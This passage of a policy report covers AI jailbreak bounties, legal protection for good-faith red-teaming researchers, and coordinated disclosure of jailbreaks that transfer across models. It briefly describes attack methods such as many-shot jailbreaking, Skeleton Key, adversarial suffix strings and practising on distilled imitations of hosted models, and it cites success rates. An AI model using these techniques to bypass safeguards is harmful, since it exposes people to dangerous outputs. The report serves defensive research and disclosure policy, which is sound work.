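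None of this justifies keeping every finding secret permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. A company can advertise that its model withstood a bounty while forbidding the people who know about its failures to mention them. Policymakers cannot find out how often safeguards fail or how quickly developers repair them.

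Other developers may also stay exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it legally ambiguous whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's wording seems stricter, since it forbids disclosing any jailbreak "outside of the Program" without consent. A participant might get that consent, but it would depend on Anthropic's willingness to help a competitor.

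Confidentiality agreements may also weaken the test by keeping good researchers away. Katie Moussouris asked why anyone would sign such an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially without a guarantee of payment. Users of the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical of the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one wrote that the subject was close to their interests but the agreement was a lot to ask. A few forum comments cannot show how many capable people stayed away, but a developer that reports no universal jailbreak should want to know, because those people may have been able to find one.

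### An agreement with limits

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose models were affected.

Anthropic has already shown that general descriptions can be published quickly. Three days after the 2025 challenge ended, it listed the kinds of technique that had worked best, such as role-play and ciphers, without printing a usable prompt. It later named the winners. If the company could safely publish that list, it is hard to see why a participant in the closed program should need permission to publish a similar account of a repaired jailbreak.

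The proposal works less well for very simple techniques. Even a one-sentence summary saying that ChatGPT revealed its training data when asked to repeat a word endlessly would have let any reader try the method within a minute. For a jailbreak that simple, the agreement could let the finder publish the model's name, the severity and the time to repair, while keeping the method secret for longer.

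The time limit also has to apply whether or not the developer produces a fix. Otherwise, a developer could keep the finder silent for longer by doing nothing. If a dangerous jailbreak still works when the limit expires, the finder could publish that it exists and how long the developer has known about it. This would put pressure on the developer without giving attackers much help.

With those two adjustments, a limited agreement would preserve most of the safety benefit of current agreements. Its main disadvantage would be to developers, who would lose control over news of their own failures. The NCSC, quoted by Intigriti, has also suggested a compromise on access in which anyone could take part but trusted testers would get extra access. A developer could then ask for confidentiality only about what that extra access revealed.

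### Bounties and illicit buyers

A common argument for bounties is that they keep vulnerabilities away from criminals. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. The incentive makes sense, but neither they nor Anthropic's program pages give black-market prices or document any sales, so it is impossible to say whether a bounty of $35,000 or $50,000 is more than a criminal buyer would pay.

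The present bounties may also not have much effect on such a seller. A jailbreak is easy to copy, so a dishonest finder could collect the reward and sell the technique before the developer fixes the flaw. Applicants have to identify themselves, which would put off many criminals. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, even though criminals have an obvious use for such jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who already use them.

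Bounties could more plausibly attract honest researchers who would otherwise post a working jailbreak on social media. Many do this now, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and some want attention or a quick fix more than money. The right to publish after a fix may matter more to them than a larger reward, but the closed programs don't offer that right.

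## What legal protection does a good-faith researcher have?

Participants in a bounty have the developer's permission to attack its model. A researcher with an ordinary account usually promised not to when signing up. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, whatever the user's motive. The researcher runs five separate risks:

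- The developer can sue for breach of contract, because anyone who opens an account accepts the terms of service.
- It can suspend the account, which does not require a court.
- Prosecutors or the developer can invoke computer-misuse law. In the United States this is mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have.
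- The developer can claim a breach of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.
- Some outputs, above all sexual images of children, can be illegal to create or possess, even for research.

A developer can promise not to sue or suspend anyone, but it cannot promise that the state won't prosecute.

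### Suspended accounts

Suspension is the best documented of these risks. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. The exception is the case of Reid Southen, an artist and coauthor of the paper, who was investigating whether the image generator Midjourney copied existing works. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban for users who try to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened new accounts and finished the project.

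Other researchers changed their plans. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated failed attempts led to suspension, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who chose milder attacks or shared results only with close contacts because they did not know how companies would react. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up.

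Researchers whose accounts were suspended often had no way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers in early 2024, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

### Prosecution and lawsuits under the CFAA

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who looks for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call it research.

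It is unclear which AI flaws the words "security flaw or vulnerability" cover. A researcher who makes an assistant leak someone's email has clearly found a security flaw. One who shows that a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants from an ethnic group probably has not, and a jailbreak is harder to classify. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complain that Congress encourages bounties and legal protection for security research but does not yet do so for AI safety research.

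Safety researchers get more help from another part of the same policy, under which breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. The department wants prosecutors to focus on people who had no authorization to use a computer at all, or who knowingly entered a part that was closed to them, such as another user's email. Someone who tries a jailbreak from their own account has done neither, so a federal prosecution seems unlikely even if the test does not count as security research.

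The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) governs only federal prosecutors, and the department can rewrite it. The policy also has no effect on civil cases, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, and the CFAA allows companies to sue. A researcher who is sued could rely on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorized access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

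### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from section 1201. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne and an industry group, the Hacking Policy Council, asked for it to cover other harmful outputs. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

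Her reasons were mostly favorable to researchers. She thought the research valuable and probably not an infringement of copyright, but she also thought that section 1201 probably didn't apply to it. She considered three kinds of barrier:

- Accounts. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may be breaking the terms of service, but is still logging in with valid credentials. Most of the district courts that have considered the question have held that this is not circumvention.
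- Rate limits. Researchers mostly deal with these by spacing out their requests, which is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.
- Safeguards. Under section 1201, a measure controls access if the user has to supply something, such as a password, to get in. A chatbot's safeguards don't work like that, since an almost infinite variety of prompts will pass them. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

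The Register of Copyrights concluded that companies' control of their own platforms was holding researchers back, and that an exemption would not change that control. She also worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar tests it did not cover were illegal.

This is the Copyright Office's view of a thin record, and a court could disagree. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, did disagree. It supported the exemption and argued that section 1201 does apply when someone uses a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a deployer writes for it. The case for applying section 1201 is stronger in that example than for an ordinary jailbreak because the safeguard hides a specific text, which might itself be copyrighted.

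An existing exemption protects good-faith security research, but only on lawfully acquired devices or with the permission of the system's owner or operator. It offers little protection to someone who tests a hosted model without permission. NTIA asked the Copyright Office to interpret the exemption as covering at least some research on bias and other harmful outputs, but the Office declined.

In the next round of rulemaking, now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The exemption for security research should therefore continue. The Office has sorted the contested renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026,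 opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The resulting exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030. Anyone who wants an exemption for AI research will need to identify a specific project that someone abandoned because of section 1201, which the last petition did not do.

### Material that is illegal to create

Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, even as a test, particularly with image and video generators. A researcher who suspects that an image model can produce sexual images of children may therefore be unable to prove it without breaking the law.

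Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI and found that only the AI Incident Database gave finders any guidance on such material. The 2024 proposal recommends that governments issue clear rules for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, create safe harbors, which might need legislation.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. An independent researcher without authorization would still be at legal risk.

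### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. Both would cover research into any behavior the developer's usage policy forbids, including bias and harmful content.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, bring no DMCA claims against them, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

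The technical safe harbor covers account suspension. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any penalized by mistake. It would also offer a research access program with independent review of proposals, and a transparent way to appeal. It could not reject research because the findings might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, and stop and report if they came across private data. They would report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

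A good-faith researcher's protection depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues want to stop companies from deciding this at their "sole discretion", as Meta and Anthropic did in early 2024. Longpre and Appel later suggested a simpler test, under which a company should take legal action only if it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules. The company would then have to identify a specific breach.

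### What developers promise now

An early draft of the proposal led OpenAI to extend its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of these terms ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

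Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 shows how a safe harbor can miss most AI research. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but it decides whether the researcher acted in good faith. The policy covers conventional security bugs and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". It welcomes reports of jailbreaks but doesn't clearly promise that the safe harbor applies to people who send them. The promise also doesn't mention account suspensions. IBM (2025) defines protected research in almost the same words as the Justice Department, so its safe harbor also centers on security flaws.

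HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research on January 20, 2026. Its legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it was meant to build on earlier efforts such as the Justice Department's policy. The AI safe harbor covers attempts to bypass safeguards and tests of unintended outputs. Companies that run programs on the platform can adopt it alongside HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, a company should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and look to common standards if they can't. The company should not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

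New programs have the older safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change a program's scope, so finders should check the scope as well as the badge on the program's page.

### Protection in Europe

Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to give a number of independent evaluators free access to their highest-risk models. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

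The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. It protects evaluators who receive access under the code, and that group may not include an outside researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account.

A law can protect researchers without any company's consent. In December 2025, Portugal exempted some public-interest security research from punishment under its cybercrime law, provided that researchers report the vulnerability promptly and do no more than necessary to find it. The exemption applies to vulnerabilities in computer systems, so, as with the US policy, it is unclear whether it covers research on jailbreaks and bias. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defense for good-faith research, but the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at creating one.

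### A banned researcher who publishes

Suppose a researcher in the United States uses her own paid account to look for a jailbreak that makes a hosted chatbot answer questions about chemical weapons. She finds one, and the developer bans her the same afternoon. She reports the jailbreak by email, waits 90 days without a reply, and publishes a general description that leaves out the prompt and the chatbot's answers. The developer's safe harbor excludes tests of the model.

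| Risk | Her protection |
|---|---|
| The ban | None, unless the developer accepts appeals |
| A lawsuit for breach of contract | None from the safe harbor, though the developer might struggle to show that she cost it much |
| Federal prosecution under the CFAA | Fairly good, because she used her own account and the Justice Department does not want charges based only on terms of service |
| A civil lawsuit under the CFAA | The Justice Department's policy does not apply, but she can cite *Van Buren* |
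| A claim under section 1201 | The Copyright Office's view that jailbreak prompts are probably not circumvention, which a court need not follow |
| Laws on dangerous information | No safe harbor covers these, so leaving out the answers is her best precaution |

Her legal position would be worse if she opened a second account to check whether the jailbreak still worked. The Copyright Office would probably not consider that circumvention. But the developer has now told her to stay out, so it could argue that she had no authorization at all, a situation the Justice Department still wants prosecutors to pursue.

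If the developer had adopted the 2024 proposal, it would have promised not to sue her and would have had to consider her appeal, but she would have lost that protection by publishing on the day of the ban. The EU code would have helped only if a signatory had given her access as an evaluator.

### Malicious users who claim good faith

Developers' main objection is that someone planning an attack can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues accept that developers can't easily tell the two apart, but reply that the legal safe harbor depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people would have broken the rules and could not claim protection.

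That answers the objection to the legal safe harbor well, but it works less well for account suspensions, which are meant to stop harm before it happens. If a developer leaves a suspicious account open because its owner might be a researcher, and the owner is actually building a weapon, a lawsuit may come too late to prevent the harm. The Register of Copyrights raised another concern, that heavy unauthorized testing could cost companies enough to affect the free or cheap services they offer the public.

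Prior registration would reduce both problems. Universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource could approve researchers and give them traceable keys to the developer's interface. Each organization would be responsible for misuse of the keys it issued. The developer could keep its classifiers running, since researchers testing the safeguards need them on anyway. Longpre and colleagues point to a precedent in social media, where the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. They acknowledge that companies could undermine the system by choosing only a few partners or excluding their critics. People outside research institutions, such as Southen, might also struggle to find a sponsor.

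Independent appeals would help people who haven't registered. They carry less risk of misuse because the account stays closed during the review, but they take more work. Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a month and 50 of them belong to researchers. If all 50 appeal, and 5% of the others appeal by falsely claiming to be researchers, reviewers would get about ten false claims for every true one. A research plan filed before the first prompt would be much better evidence than an explanation written after the ban, so even a developer that doesn't want to approve researchers in advance has good reason to let them register.

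## Who tells the other developers when one attack works on many models?

The banned researcher dealt with only one developer. If her jailbreak had also worked on four rival chatbots, she would have needed five reporting channels and five answers about when she could publish. She could not have relied on the first developer to warn its competitors.

### Why attacks transfer

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models represent language similarly. They also use similar examples to teach refusal, so an unusual format missing from one company's examples may be missing from everyone's. Some developers train a new model on an existing model's answers, a method called distillation, which makes the two models more alike.

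In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested how much this resemblance affects whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and collected ten answers to each. They measured resemblance by giving the models 10,000 harmless prompts and checking how often two models represented the same prompts as close neighbors. When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. Some less similar pairs also shared jailbreaks.

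They then trained student models on answers from another developer's model, the teacher. The training data included the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions but none to harmful ones. After this training, jailbreaks developed on the students worked better on the teacher. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the team made the models more alike and transfer rose as a result. It also means an attacker could practice on an imitation of a hosted model without the developer noticing.

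Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit something basic in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. If so, developers can't assume their models are safe just because they wrote their own refusal examples. A model distilled from another may be less safe than the original. In his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

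### How often attacks transfer

Zou and colleagues (2023) published the best-known early measurements in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search on open models to find strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on hosted models. At least one string worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The strings may have worked so often on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

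Attacks still transfer easily between open models. *JailBound* (2026) tuned prompts on an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters. The prompts succeeded 56.5% of the time on a larger model from the same family and 24% to 50% of the time on four of Meta's Llama models. They worked less often on Google's Gemini models, and least often on hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found that attacks developed on small models often worked on larger ones in the same family.

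*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack using a specially altered image barely transferred to leading hosted models. With the attack, GPT-5's compliance with the test requests rose from 24% to 26%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 30% to 20%. The researchers had built the image on a much smaller open model and attributed the poor transfer to the difference in size, though better safeguards could also explain it.

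Handwritten techniques can transfer much better. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 mostly public techniques into attacks on four leading hosted models. They called an attack universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subjects. Of 500 attacks assembled by experts, 385 were universal on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least 116 were therefore universal on both, though perhaps in different subjects. None were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

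This appears to be the research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave summarized without naming the models. It does not show that the last two models are safe. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues adapted the methods behind public prompts because they expected exact copies, which developers block, to work poorly. A warning to other developers should therefore explain the method and include several variants. If it contains only one prompt, a developer may find that the prompt fails and wrongly conclude that its model is safe.

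### Four attacks that affected several developers

Zou and colleagues told the companies behind the hosted models about their attack before publishing it in July 2023. The companies could block the strings printed in the paper, but the team also released its code, which anyone could run on an open model to produce new strings.

In the next case, the finder was itself a developer. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described an attack that fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Before publishing it, Anthropic confidentially briefed researchers at universities and competing companies and started using defenses on its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, which Meserole directs, helped notify researchers at other firms about several of Anthropic's jailbreak publications, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind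 Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025).

In June 2024, Microsoft published Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that persuades a model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. Microsoft had found that it worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. It shared the findings with other developers and added protection for models it hosted on its Azure cloud service. That protection could not cover people running their own copies of Meta's open model, Llama 3.

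The fourth case went through a coordinator. Two researchers had each found a jailbreak that worked on many chatbots with almost no change in wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) lists eight affected chatbots for the first jailbreak and seven for the second. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the note on April 25, so the first five companies had 50 days' notice and X had 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for notifying Microsoft.

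CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but its note contains a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the first finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability, and its entry is marked "Not Affected". The other companies may have answered privately. A deployer reading the note could not tell which chatbots still had the problem.

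| Attack | Who gave notice | Who received it | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' strings, 2023 | The researchers | Developers of the hosted models they attacked | Developers could block the published strings |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Anthropic | Researchers at universities and other AI companies | Anthropic added defenses to its own models |
| Skeleton Key, 2024 | Microsoft | Other AI developers | Microsoft protected models on Azure |
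| VU#667211, 2025 | CERT/CC | Seven developers, on three dates | CERT/CC reported changes without saying who made them |

Anthropic and Microsoft already had contacts at rival companies, which most outside researchers lack. CERT/CC's notice looks the least orderly, partly because it lists a date for each company. The announcements of the other three attacks don't, so outsiders cannot check whether every developer had a fair chance to respond.

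Commercial bounty programs can also notify several developers. 0DIN (2025) lists a jailbreak that works on both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. It disclosed the jailbreak on March 13, 2025, and published it 141 days later.

### Disclosure to six developers at once

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and, with a coordinator's help, tries it 100 times on each of six models. Developers A to E host their own models, and developer F has released open weights. The coordinator sends all six the same report on January 11, 2027, and plans to publish 60 days later, on March 12.

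| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | What the developer does | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hosted | 62 | Blocks the attack by day 8 | Asks A not to describe the attack yet |
| B, hosted | 48 | Blocks it by day 35 | Tests variants with B |
| C, hosted | 31 | Asks for two more weeks on day 50 | Checks whether C has made real progress |
| D, hosted | 12 | Never answers | Sends reminders and tries other contacts |
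| E, hosted | 0 | Finds a variant that works | Adds E to the affected developers |
| F, open weights | 85 | Prepares a filter and warns deployers | Helps F reach companies that host copies |

The coordinator first has to decide whom to tell. Developer E's model seems safe because the attack failed on it 100 times, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and another wording may work better. Telling E adds another chance of a leak. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking the report, the risk of a leak rises from about 10% with five recipients to 11% with six. That increase is small enough to be worth accepting so that E can find out whether a variant works.

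Whoever reports an attack may need to tell cloud companies as well as developers. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can share a transferable vulnerability with other affected developers and with platforms that host the models. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developers.

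All six need to publish on the same date because an announcement by one would help people attack the others. A can still install its fix immediately because a classifier on its servers, unlike a software patch, gives attackers no file to study. They may notice that the jailbreak has stopped working, but they would learn much less from that than from an announcement.

C's request is harder, because moving the date leaves D's and F's users without a public warning for two more weeks. Transluce allows extensions by mutual agreement when a developer shows a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The coordinator could apply a similar test by asking C for a partial fix and results on new variants. If C has made progress, the coordinator moves the date once, to March 26.

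D's silence shouldn't delay publication, or any developer could keep an attack secret by ignoring its email. If D hasn't answered by the deadline, the public notice can list its model as affected and give the date the coordinator first wrote. Transluce reserves the right to give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Withholding notice protects the finder but also penalizes the developer's users, so a coordinator that can shield the finder's identity should normally send the notice anyway.

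Secrecy does little to protect open-weight models like F's, so the embargo mainly benefits the five hosted models. F can still give deployers a filter during the embargo, as long as the filter doesn't reveal how the attack works.

If someone posts the prompt online on day 40, the embargo has lost most of its purpose. The coordinator should tell all six developers that day and publish a short warning that doesn't repeat the prompt. A and B have already blocked the attack. C and E can use a crude filter, even one that blocks some harmless requests, while they work on a better one.

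### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The largest AI companies have a permanent channel for warning one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They can share jailbreaks, signs of an attempted break-in, and evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

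Under the agreement, companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security work, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

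SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members, so three of the eight chatbots in CERT/CC's note (Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral's) came from companies outside the agreement. Outside researchers cannot use the channel directly either, so their reports reach it only if a member passes them on.

The Forum has published little about how members use the agreement. Its February *Progress Update* (2026) reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and that this had helped them improve their models. In May, the Forum again reported improvements. It did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared, how quickly, or how many they had blocked. The Forum's *Publications* page, whose latest entry is from July 31, 2026, lists no later update on the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and publish how much they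 use it.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that sharing information is not enough. Google belongs to the Forum, yet 231 of the 500 expert-built attacks were universal on its model. Most of the techniques came from public sources, so Google probably had warning of them. A company can receive every report and still decide not to spend the money or accept the extra refusals that a strong defense requires.

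In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with other AI companies, and it was still working on this in May. Other groups are also forming. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported in July that the new alliance did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three companies are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. More groups will not help much if a finder still has to work out which group each developer belongs to.

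### Proposals for a central body

Longpre and Appel describe in more detail the shared infrastructure that they and their colleagues proposed in 2025. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send flaw reports to data providers, model developers, websites that host weights, application makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the disclosure window and handle requests for more time. The public would learn of these flaws after the window ended.

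Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would do more but concentrate on jailbreaks. It would check finders' identities, grade their reports, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help finders publish and would pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also report how often jailbreaks occurred in each model, how severe they were, and how long repairs took.

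With either body, the researcher in the six-model example could have sent one report and left the coordinator to find the right contacts. FLARE-AI already routes reports to several recipients, but it cannot set a common date or follow up with a developer that doesn't answer. A permanent staff could do both and notice when two finders report the same method.

The larger benefit of a clearinghouse may be that it could publish repair times. A developer that ignores a report usually suffers no consequences unless the finder goes public. If a clearinghouse reported every quarter that one company took 90 days to block attacks that others blocked in ten, customers and governments could pressure that company.

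The most serious objection is that a central clearinghouse could accumulate working attacks. If it received 200 reports a year and developers took 60 days to fix each, it would hold about 33 unfixed attacks at any time. Anyone who stole them could use them on several companies' models at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse host shared attack data for training classifiers. If it kept every report for that purpose, it would have 1,000 after five years, and many of the older attacks might still work on open models.

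The body could reduce this danger by encrypting each report so that only the affected developers could read it. After the fix, it could keep just the dates, severity and recipients. It could not then check old attacks against new models itself, but developers could rerun the attacks and send back the results. This seems a better starting point than a shared archive, because most of the benefit comes from notifying developers and recording how long they take to respond.

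Competition law also matters because the participants are rivals. A report about how a jailbreak works has an obvious safety purpose, but discussing when each company will release its next model could reveal commercial plans. A neutral coordinator could collect release dates from each company separately and announce only the publication date. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and argued that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new ones. He runs one of those channels, but his argument about speed is reasonable because a new institution would need time to earn developers' trust.

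If developers funded a central body and could withdraw their money after a bad grade, its staff would have reason to be lenient. Fixed contributions over several years would weaken that pressure. The body should also accept reports about companies that don't contribute, because an attack developed on their models may work on everyone else's. Contributors would then pay for some of their competitors' security, which could make the fund hard to sustain.

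Trust between countries may be the hardest problem. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, governments would learn of a jailbreak when the developers do. A Chinese developer might not want a US-based body to give American officials a working attack on its model, and an American developer would have the same worry about a body in Beijing. Governments could initially receive only the severity and the names of the affected models, though they would then have to trust the coordinator's assessment. Some cooperation is already possible, as DeepSeek answered within three weeks, according to CERT/CC's note.

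## When should the details of an attack be published?

A coordinator can get several developers to agree on a publication date, but the finder still has to decide what to publish. The finder could release working prompts and code, outline the method, or announce only that the attack exists.

### A field that publishes quickly

Machine-learning researchers usually post papers online before a conference has reviewed them, and the first team to post normally gets the credit. Waseda University keeps an automatically compiled list of papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defenses against them. The list has 226 papers for August 2026, or about seven a day. A team that waits 90 days to publish, as the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data did, may see a rival publish the same attack first.

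Other researchers also expect to be able to repeat published work. The prompts and code they need to check an attack also let other people use it. Software researchers have the same problem, but they can usually publish everything once a patch is out. When someone finds a weakness in a model, it may still be unfixed at the end of the disclosure window.

### What conferences require

The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has one sentence on disclosure: authors who expose a security vulnerability "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This works if the owner has a reasonable procedure, but it doesn't help with a jailbreak of a Google or Meta model, because both companies exclude jailbreaks from their programs. It also seems to let a developer decide when a paper can appear, if the developer's rules require its permission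 to publish. Under the same handbook, authors should give enough information to reproduce their results, though they can describe their code instead of releasing it.

Security conferences have more detailed rules. For its 2027 meeting, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors to tell vendors about a vulnerability by the rebuttal deadline, when replies to reviewers are due. The chairs extend this deadline only in exceptional cases, and reviewers can reject a paper if its authors have not told the vendor. But the rule sets no minimum wait between notice and publication. Authors may post their paper online during review, so they could meet the deadline by notifying the vendor and posting the attack on the same day. They would then have to persuade reviewers that they had avoided "gratuitous harm" to users, as the conference also expects.

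Every submission to the symposium includes an ethics statement. The organizers could therefore count how many attack papers reported notifying a developer, and record how long before publication they did so, without asking authors for anything new.

The USENIX Security Symposium is stricter about sharing code. For 2026, USENIX required authors to share the code and data behind their results when they submitted a paper, but let them hold back attack methods until defenses were in place. According to the symposium's call for artifacts, even a conditionally accepted paper could be rejected if an author withheld material without a satisfactory reason. For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) still lets authors keep material from the public because of "adversarial risk", but asks them to show it to reviewers if at all possible. This is a good compromise because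 a few experts can check the attack before anyone else can copy it.

In 2026, USENIX required every paper to analyze who its research and publication might harm or help. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that this kind of analysis is a common starting point even for people who disagree about ethical theory. It is especially useful for jailbreaks, because the likely victims are often neither the model's users nor its developer. The 2027 rules strongly encourage an ethics appendix but no longer require one, although reviewers can still ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

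USENIX will also delay publication if the authors ask. Papers accepted in the first round for 2027 normally appear after January 14, but USENIX can hold one until August 11, the first day of the symposium. This gives authors up to 209 more days, which is longer than most disclosure windows.

### Publishing everything, waiting, or leaving out the method

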